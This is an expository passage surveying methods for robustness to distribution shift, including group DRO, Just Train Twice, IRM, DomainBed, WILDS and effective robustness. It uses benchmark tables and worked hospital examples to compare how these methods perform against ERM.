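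The remedy is DRO with a chi-square set large enough to include any group above a chosen minimum share, so that no such group's loss can exceed the worst-case loss. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that if this worst-case loss stays low enough in every round, and enough new users arrive from each group, no group falls below the minimum share. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice. In a simulation with two groups of equal initial size, ERM's accuracy on the group that shrank fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO's stayed at about 80%.

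Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on people, using software that suggests the next word of a tweet. The training data were 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. For each mixture, they trained one model with ERM and one with DRO. They then asked 1,000 online workers to each retype ten tweets in one of the dialects with the help of one model. DRO raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. The workers answered only once, so Hashimoto and colleagues simulated changes in user numbers with the formula above rather than observing them over time. The workers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

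Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples that DRO protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination. They also note that an attacker could create high-loss examples that resemble a minority.

### Inferring groups from a first model's errors

Another approach is to train a model that will probably fail on the rare groups, and to use its failures in place of group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest version:

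1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set that repeats each of these examples a fixed number of times and contains all the others once.
4. Train a second model on this set with ERM.

This relies on a pattern seen with group DRO, in which an ERM model that can't fit every example tends to misclassify the rare groups. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the collected examples, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

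The other 81% also mattered. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the collected examples, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each collected image with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. The gain comes from the mix of groups in the collection rather than the difficulty of the images.

#### Learning from Failure

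Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time. They observed that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended one. In a dataset where each digit usually has its own colour, a network trained to predict the digit relied on colour, but one trained to predict the colour did not rely on the digit. The network also learned the harmful shortcut early in training, before fitting the examples that contradict it.

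The first network uses a loss that exaggerates this tendency:

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the usual one. With $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.81$ keeps 90% of its usual influence and one with $p=0.01$ keeps 10%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network trains with the ordinary loss but weights each example by

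$$\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_1+\ell_2},$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the ordinary losses of the first and second networks. An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.25.

The two-network method depends on the exaggeration produced by the first network's loss. When 99% of the training digits had their usual colour, the method reached 74.0% accuracy on test images in which colour was unrelated to the digit, compared with 50.3% for ERM. With an ordinary loss for the first network, the method reached only 49.9%.

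Nam and colleagues compare their observation to earlier findings that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late. This similarity weakens the method, which can give mislabelled examples the same high weight as examples from a neglected group.

#### Environment inference

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses the first model to divide the training data into two environments. It looks for the division that makes the reliability of the model's predictions differ most between them. If the first model looks only at the background, one environment should contain the images where bird and background match, and the other the rest. The model's predictions are then always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second. Group DRO can use the two environments as its groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3%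 for ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups.

Environment inference fails if the first model doesn't rely on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues showed this with coloured digits by varying how many training labels were wrong. When fewer than a tenth were wrong, the digit's shape predicted the label better than its colour did. ERM therefore learned the shape and did well, but environment inference did badly.

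### Why CVaR helps less

CVaR needs no group labels in training either. Liu and colleagues compared it with the methods above. They chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
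| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO (true groups) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, Just Train Twice closed three-quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. On CelebA, it had an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM. CVaR helped substantially only on CelebA, where its average accuracy was only 82.5%.

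CVaR worked best on CelebA when it trained on the 0.852% of examples with the highest losses, which is also the share of blond men in the training data. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers this group, but the bound is loose. Those examples included only 13% of the blond men, whereas Just Train Twice gave extra weight to about 95% of them.

CVaR's selection also changes as the model learns. On Waterbirds, it sometimes included as few as a fifth of the waterbirds on land. To test whether these changes matter, Liu and colleagues made Just Train Twice update its set of errors during the second training run. Updating every 10 or 20 passes lowered worst-group accuracy to 77.1% and 72.1%, while updating every 30 or 50 passes gave 86.8% and 88.6%. They tested this only on Waterbirds and had no theoretical explanation for the result.

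### The labels needed to choose settings

None of these methods uses group labels to train the model, but each has settings to choose. In Just Train Twice, the first model must train long enough to learn the common pattern, but not so long that it fits the exceptions. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well, and worst-group accuracy fell with much shorter or longer training. Liu and colleagues found good settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared. The table again shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

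| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without group labels, Just Train Twice is no better on CelebA than ERM with standard settings, which scored 41.1% in the original group DRO experiments. Choosing settings by average accuracy tended to favour weaker regularisation and longer training, which both undo the effect of reweighting.

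These results are still used as a baseline. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list Just Train Twice on CelebA at 81.1% with validation labels and 40.6% without, and both figures match the 2021 paper. They give the average accuracy as 88.0% in both cases, but in the 2021 paper that is the figure for the model chosen with group labels.

A small number of labels can be enough. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled images. Labelling so few images takes little work, but someone must already know which groups to label.

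Environment inference similarly depends on group labels for tuning. Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings on CivilComments, and elsewhere reused settings from earlier work where they could. They describe the results as an optimistic view of what the approach can do.

### A benchmark with no group labels

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much performance depends on group labels. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then trained again with the best combination using three random seeds. They repeated the comparison with group labels in both training and validation data, in validation data only, and in neither.

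When there were no group labels, they chose models by worst-class accuracy, which is the accuracy on the class the model predicts worst and needs only the ordinary labels. Methods that normally use groups used the classes as groups instead. The table gives some of the worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
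| CVaR | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.1 |
| Group DRO over classes | 73.1 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| DFR over classes | 89.0 | 73.7 | 66.2 |

On average, Just Train Twice did no better than ERM, and Learning from Failure did worse. Balancing the classes helped more than inferring groups. The Waterbirds results are less informative because that dataset's validation set has balanced backgrounds, so worst-class accuracy already reflects the rare groups.

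Yang and colleagues also compared rules for deciding when to stop training. On six datasets, stopping when worst-class accuracy was highest gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below the best achievable with group labels. Stopping when average accuracy was highest left it 15.0 points below. The difference between the two rules was largest on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

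Worst-class accuracy works well when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do. If the classes are equally common and the spurious feature misleads the model equally often in each, worst-class accuracy is the same as average accuracy. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, the two rules differed by only 0.4 points.

The gains also depended on the type of shift. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, and by 11.9 points where one class was rare. It made no difference where some attributes were uncommon, and slightly lowered accuracy where the test data contained attributes missing from training. Higher worst-group accuracy tended to come with lower precision on the worst class, which could mean more false alarms in medical diagnosis.

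### Newer methods without group labels

Most methods for correcting spurious features still require group labels. In the 2026 comparison by Delzer and Bender, counterfactual knowledge distillation was the only correction method that didn't need them, and it relied on a teacher. Several recent papers propose methods that work without group labels, usually by using another source of information.

*SAGE* uses pretrained image models. It first clusters the training images of each class by feature similarity, assuming that images with the same shortcut will often fall in the same cluster. It then fine-tunes an image generator to produce new examples of each cluster. *SAGE* adds synthetic images from rare clusters to the training set. It also generates a second set, balanced across clusters, to replace the group-labelled images that DFR uses to retrain the last layer.

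| Method (worst-group accuracy, %) | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 73.2 | 44.6 | – |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| DFR | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |

By this comparison, the synthetic images provide most of the benefit of group labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, and more than the full benefit on MetaShift. Luo and colleagues state that the method needs no group labels for training or model selection. But it has other settings, including the similarity at which clusters merge, and a user without labels can't check whether they suit a new dataset. The three datasets are also favourable cases because their shortcuts are easy to see. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a rare cluster may instead reflect an unusual pose or lighting.

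*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces group labels with the name of the broader category that the task concerns, such as "bird" for Waterbirds. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, indicates which parts of an image match that word, and the classifier discards features from the rest. Nobody has to label the groups in the training images, but the user has to supply knowledge about which features are legitimate. The name can rule out a misleading background but not a misleading feature of the bird itself, so the method spreads the classifier's reliance over as many of the bird's features as possible.

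*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) proposes using a model's uncertainty to find examples where it relies too heavily on spurious features. Uncertainty is ambiguous in much the same way as high loss, because a model may also be uncertain about a blurred or mislabelled image.

True group labels still give better results on the standard tests. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses these labels in training to penalise reliance on features that differ between groups of the same class. It reports worst-group accuracies of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, 1.7 and 5.7 points above *SAGE*.

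## Learning what stays the same across several environments

Group DRO and the methods that infer groups protect parts of the population that already occur in the training data. A new hospital is usually not a mixture of the old ones, so a guarantee over mixtures doesn't cover it. Domain generalisation addresses this case by seeking a model that also works in an environment from which no data are available during training, not even unlabelled inputs. The training data are labelled examples from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and they record which environment each example came from.

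Differences between the known environments may show which features to trust. If a feature's relation to the outcome varies among them, it will probably vary again in a new environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that the common practice of shuffling all the data together discards this information.

### Two training hospitals and a third

In an invented example, half the patients at each of three hospitals have pneumonia. A feature of the X-ray agrees with the diagnosis if it is present in a patient with pneumonia or absent in a patient without it. A shadow agrees for 75% of patients at every hospital. The mark left by a portable X-ray machine agrees for 90% of patients at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, because both use the machine mainly for their sickest patients. Hospital C uses it mainly for routine screening, so the mark agrees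 for only 10% of patients there. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the shadow and the mark are unrelated.

The training data come equally from A and B. Following the mark is right for 85% of these patients and following the shadow is right for 75%, so ERM follows the mark. At C, it is then right for 10% of patients. Group DRO also follows the mark, because the mark is right for 80% of patients even at the worse training hospital. In any mixture of A and B, the mark is right for 80% to 90% of patients, so no mixture resembles C.

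Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset with the same structure, called Colored MNIST, by colouring handwritten digits red or green. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training environments, but more strongly in one than in the other. In the test, they reversed the relation between colour and label.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment:

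$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this very hard to solve. The practical version therefore fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and penalises the model if an environment would prefer a different multiplier:

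$$\min_{f}\;\sum_e\Big[R_e(f)+\lambda\Big(\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the hospital example, 1 means that a feature or disease is present, −1 means that it is absent, and the loss is squared error. The table compares the best score that uses only the mark with the best score that uses only the shadow.

| Score | Loss at A | Loss at B | Derivative at A | Derivative at B | Loss at C |
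|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × mark | 0.37 | 0.65 | −0.14 | 0.14 | 2.61 |
| 0.5 × shadow | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The mark score's loss is lowest when it is multiplied by 1.14 at hospital A and by 0.86 at hospital B. The training losses add up to 1.02 for the mark and 1.50 for the shadow, while the squared derivatives add up to 0.039 for the mark and 0 for the shadow. The shadow score therefore has the lower penalized loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. If the model can use any weighted sum of the two features, only the shadow score and a score of zero for everyone have zero penalty, and the shadow score has the lower loss of the two.

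The method is motivated by causality. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes the outcome, $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2=Y+\text{noise}$. The noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in both. A regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because $X_2$ is usually close to $Y$. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives $X_1$ a weight of 1 in both. If something later disturbs $X_2$, only the regression on $X_1$ alone still works. Under their assumptions about which changes can occur, a predictor is invariant across all possible environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$.

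### Risk extrapolation and feature matching

Krueger and colleagues proposed risk extrapolation in 2020. It can be understood as group DRO with negative weights. Suppose the weights on $m$ environments must still sum to 1, but each may go down to $-b$. The adversary gives every environment except the worst a weight of $-b$, and the worst case becomes

$$(1+mb)\max_e R_e-b\sum_e R_e.$$

With $b=0$, this is group DRO. In the hospital example, the mark's error rate is 10% at A and 20% at B, so its worst case is 20% plus $b$ times 10 percentage points. The shadow's worst case is 25% for every $b$, so it is lower than the mark's once $b$ exceeds 0.5. At $b=7$, the weights are 8 for B and −7 for A. These reproduce hospital C exactly, where the mark's accuracy is $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$. Such weights extrapolate far beyond both hospitals along the line from A to B, which helps only if the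 new environment differs from the old ones in roughly the way they differ from each other.

V-REx, the variant that most comparisons use, replaces the maximum with a variance penalty:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

The variance appears in V-REx for the same reason that the standard deviation appears in the formula for chi-square DRO, which holds at any radius once negative weights are allowed. However, V-REx can penalise a good rule because one environment is noisier than another. In the regression example, predicting from the cause $X_1$ gives losses of 10 and 20, and V-REx penalises this difference while IRM does not.

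CORAL ignores the outcomes and compares the features that enter the network's last layer. It adds a penalty such as

$$\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2+\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2\Big),$$

where $\mu_e$ and $C_e$ are the mean and covariance of the features in environment $e$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This suits differences such as the staining of tissue slides, which change the features without changing the disease. It doesn't help in the hospital example. Half the patients at both A and B have the mark, so a model that keeps only the mark has identical feature statistics at the two hospitals and pays no penalty. Matching can also remove real information. If one hospital treats more severe cases, shadows should be more common there, and CORAL pushes the network to hide the difference.

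### How many environments IRM needs

With two hospitals and one misleading mark, IRM finds the right rule, but a second misleading mark can make it fail. Suppose the first mark agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients at A and 80% at B, and the second for 80% at A and 90% at B. The sum of the two marks is then equally reliable at both hospitals, so it passes IRM's test. It also predicts the diagnosis more accurately than the shadow does, at 85% (with ties broken at random) against 75%. IRM therefore selects the sum, and fails at any hospital where both marks' correlations with the diagnosis reverse.

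Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that this problem is general. In their model, the label is 1 or −1, and the input is a function of two sets of normally distributed features. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation between the $d_e$ environmental features and the label changes. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. If the input is a linear function of the features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor when $E>d_e$. When $E\le d_e$, IRM relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Having more environments than environmental features may be difficult in practice, because an image may contain thousands of such features and few datasets come from thousands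 of hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear functions is more pessimistic. A flexible model can follow the invariant rule near the training data and the ERM rule everywhere else. IRM's penalty depends only on the training data, so using the ERM rule elsewhere barely changes it. They proved that such a model can be nearly optimal for IRM's penalised objective and still make the same predictions as ERM on almost every example from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental features reverse there, the model's accuracy is close to zero. The same arguments apply to V-REx and several other variants.

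These theorems describe what can go wrong, but some problems are easier. Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their guarantee for linear models needs a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters, but they often found two sufficient in practice. In simulations with three training environments and ten non-causal inputs, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM in all eight set-ups, usually by orders of magnitude. A single number controlled how the environments differed, which probably made it harder for misleading features to cancel out.

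More training environments don't remove every difficulty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example where the training environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor, but there is more than one, and the one that performs best in training does worse than another in unseen environments.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had reported improvements from dozens of domain generalisation methods, but they had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of these methods, including ERM, under equal conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two contain digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The others include photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings of objects, and photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in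 different places.

They held out each environment in turn and trained on the rest. For every method and held-out environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 combinations in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments;
- by leaving out one training environment at a time and averaging the accuracy on the omitted ones;
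- by accuracy on examples from the test environment, which they call an oracle because a real user wouldn't have this information.

The table shows the average test accuracy, in per cent, over the seven datasets. MMD is a feature-matching method like CORAL, but it uses a more general measure of difference.

| Method | Training environments | Leave one out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
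| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

No method beat ERM by more than a point under any rule. ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, a set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, ERM scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They credit a larger pretrained network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from these too.

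IRM ranks eighth of nine methods when models are selected using data from the training environments, and second under oracle selection. Nearly all of this difference comes from Colored MNIST, where IRM scores 51.8% with training-environment selection and 70.2% with oracle selection, compared with 52.0% and 58.5% for ERM. On the other six datasets, IRM's oracle average is 1.8 points below ERM's.

In the hospital example, suppose the search produces one model that follows the mark and one that follows the shadow. On held-out patients from A and B, the mark model is right 85% of the time and the shadow model 75%. Validation that leaves out one hospital at a time also favours the mark model, which is right for at least 80% of patients at each hospital. The shadow model does better only on data from C. The user can therefore discard the right model even when the method produces it. Gulrajani and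 Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.

Later work adopted the protocol, sometimes with a smaller search. *PGrad* (2023), which proposes a training method, held out 20% of each training environment for selection but tried only two combinations of settings from a narrow range, and repeated the search three times. With so few trials, a method that needs careful tuning may look worse than it is.

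### WILDS

DomainBed's results might not carry over to practice, since few people would train a classifier on photographs and then use it on cartoons. WILDS is a closer test because its shifts come from real applications. Koh and colleagues trained each method on one set of environments, such as 200 or more wildlife cameras, chose its settings on a second set, and tested it on a third. The table covers six of the ten datasets. Higher scores are better throughout, and the last four columns show out-of-distribution results.

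| Task and shift | Measure | ERM, in-distribution | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal species, new cameras | F1 score averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | Accuracy in worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellites, new countries | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
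| Star ratings of reviews, new users | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile user (%) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments | Worst-group accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

For the satellite tasks, the gap reflects the distribution shift because it comes from a controlled comparison like the one for wheat. For reviews and comments, the in-distribution figure is the overall average. The 18-point gap for reviews therefore mainly measures how unequally the model performs across users, and Koh and colleagues found similar inequality among users whose reviews were in the training data. For land use, the shifts in region and time compounded each other, with accuracy differing between regions only when the images also came from later years.

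ERM was best or close to best on every task except toxic comments, where group DRO, CORAL and IRM all did better. The groups in that task's test data also occur in training, which is the situation group DRO was designed for. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to their implementation, which sampled the rare groups more often. The only other gain over ERM in the table is CORAL's 1.8-point lead on the wildlife photographs. The tumour results varied by six to eight points between training runs, too much to tell whether ERM or group DRO is better.

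IRM scored half as high as ERM on the wildlife data even with over 200 training cameras, which suggests that having many environments isn't enough. Koh and colleagues add that CORAL and group DRO were designed for other problems, and that future methods might make better use of so many environments.

The two benchmarks gave different results on model selection. On DomainBed, held-out examples from the training environments were a better guide than a left-out environment. On WILDS, a separate set of validation environments worked as well or better. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because WILDS has more environments. One unseen set of cameras resembles another, but a model's performance on cartoons is a poor guide to its performance on photographs.

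### Explanations from 2025

More recently, researchers have tried to explain why ERM is hard to beat. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute this to hidden confounders, which are unrecorded causes of both the inputs and the outcome. Suppose patients at hospital A receive doses of 1, 2 and 3 and have recovery scores of 9, 10 and 11. Hospital B treats more severe cases, giving doses of 5, 6 and 7, and its patients score 3, 4 and 5. Each extra unit of dose raises the score by 1 within either hospital, but a line fitted through all six patients falls by about 1.1 per unit. Because severity isn't recorded, the relation between dose and recovery differs between the hospitals, and no rule based on dose alone is invariant.

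In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ERM, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the error. In the example, a model that is also given each hospital's average dose can fit all six patients exactly. Using it at a new hospital requires the doses of a group of patients there, but not their outcomes. Average dose must also reflect severity in the same way there. This approach models the differences between environments that IRM is designed to ignore.

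Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do when the training environments don't contain enough information to determine the worst case. They study a linear model,

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{\star\top}X_e+\xi,$$

in which only the shift $A_e$ differs between environments, and hidden confounding can make the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ dependent. The training data determine the true coefficients $\beta^\star$ only in directions in which the training environments shifted. In other directions, many values of $\beta^\star$ fit the data equally well. Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second worst case, over all of these values up to a maximum size that the user supplies.

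If the test environment shifts in a new direction with squared size $\gamma'$, the shift adds

$$\gamma'\,(C+|b|)^2$$

to the worst-case loss. Here $b$ is the model's weight in that direction, and $C$ is the largest possible size of the unknown coefficient. With $C=1$, a weight of 0.5 adds $2.25\gamma'$ and a weight of zero adds $\gamma'$. For large new shifts, the best model therefore ignores the new direction altogether, and even then its worst-case loss grows in proportion to $\gamma'$. For small ones, it pays to keep some weight there, because the direction still helps to predict $Y$ in familiar conditions.

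They tested this on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 problems, the model predicted one gene's activity from that of the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which experimenters had disabled one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and DRIG, which protect against stronger versions of shifts seen in training, performed best. When some test cells had a different gene disabled, a shift not seen in training, both did worse than ordinary least squares, which is ERM for linear regression. The new method then had lower errors than all of them, and its errors stayed relatively stable as the shifts grew.

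## Broader pretraining data as a source of robustness

Developers can keep ERM and train on broader data instead of changing the training objective. Comparing the two approaches requires some care because a model that is more accurate in general usually does better on shifted data too, even if the shift lowers its accuracy as much as any other model's.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate robustness from general accuracy. They take many ordinary models and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its out-of-distribution accuracy beyond that prediction:

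$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose that ordinary models with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% at their home hospital score 64%, 72% and 82% at another one. A new model scores 80% at home and 77% at the other hospital, so its effective robustness is $77-72=5$ points. A second new model scores 90% at home and 79% at the other hospital. It is more accurate than the first at both hospitals, but its effective robustness is $79-82=-3$ points.

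Effective robustness can therefore rise while accuracy falls. If the developers made the new model by modifying an ordinary one that scored 90% and 82%, the modification lowered accuracy at the other hospital by 5 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted data "relative robustness" and consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive.

### What helped on natural shifts

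"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, made by altering existing images with noise, blur or deliberate attacks. The natural shifts used unaltered images and included ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds.

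Adversarial training and special data augmentation often helped on synthetic shifts but rarely on natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. On one set of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

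Training on more diverse data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. One model trained on 300 million images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, while another trained on the same images gained nothing. Quantity alone didn't help. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of its size, changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

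The comparison included no DRO models, because Taori and colleagues knew of none trained on ImageNet. It is therefore only indirect evidence about DRO.

### The line between the two accuracies

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models to find out how general this pattern is. They converted each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the WILDS satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks followed the same line. Changing a model's settings, training time or training set size moved it along the line.

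A simple model shows how such a line can arise. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the input be normally distributed in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\beta$ is now a number, and changes $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 has in-distribution accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. Substituting the shifted values gives

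$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on how closely the classifier's direction aligns with the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, so this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The invented hospital figures follow such a line with a slope of 0.7. An accuracy of 90% has a probit value of 1.28, and multiplying this by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to an accuracy of 82%.

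In this model, a classifier can deviate from the line only if $\theta$ and $\Delta$ are related. This can happen when an adversary who knows the classifier chooses $\Delta$, which is the case DRO is designed for. It can also happen when additional training data contains information about $\Delta$, which is how pretraining could help.

Pretraining only sometimes helped in this way. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, training them further on the task's own data. On the satellite images, these networks were more accurate but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera angles but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

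The linear relation also has exceptions. On the tumour slides from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear fit explained only 44% of the variation. As the theory predicts, the figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, and concept shift can break the relation too.

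### How CLIP left the line

In 2021, OpenAI released the first models to rise well above the line on many natural shifts. Their training method, CLIP, uses 400 million captioned images from the web. It trains one network to turn images into features and another to do the same for text, so that each image's features are closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. The model can then classify an image without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each class, and picking the closest. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lose about 6.

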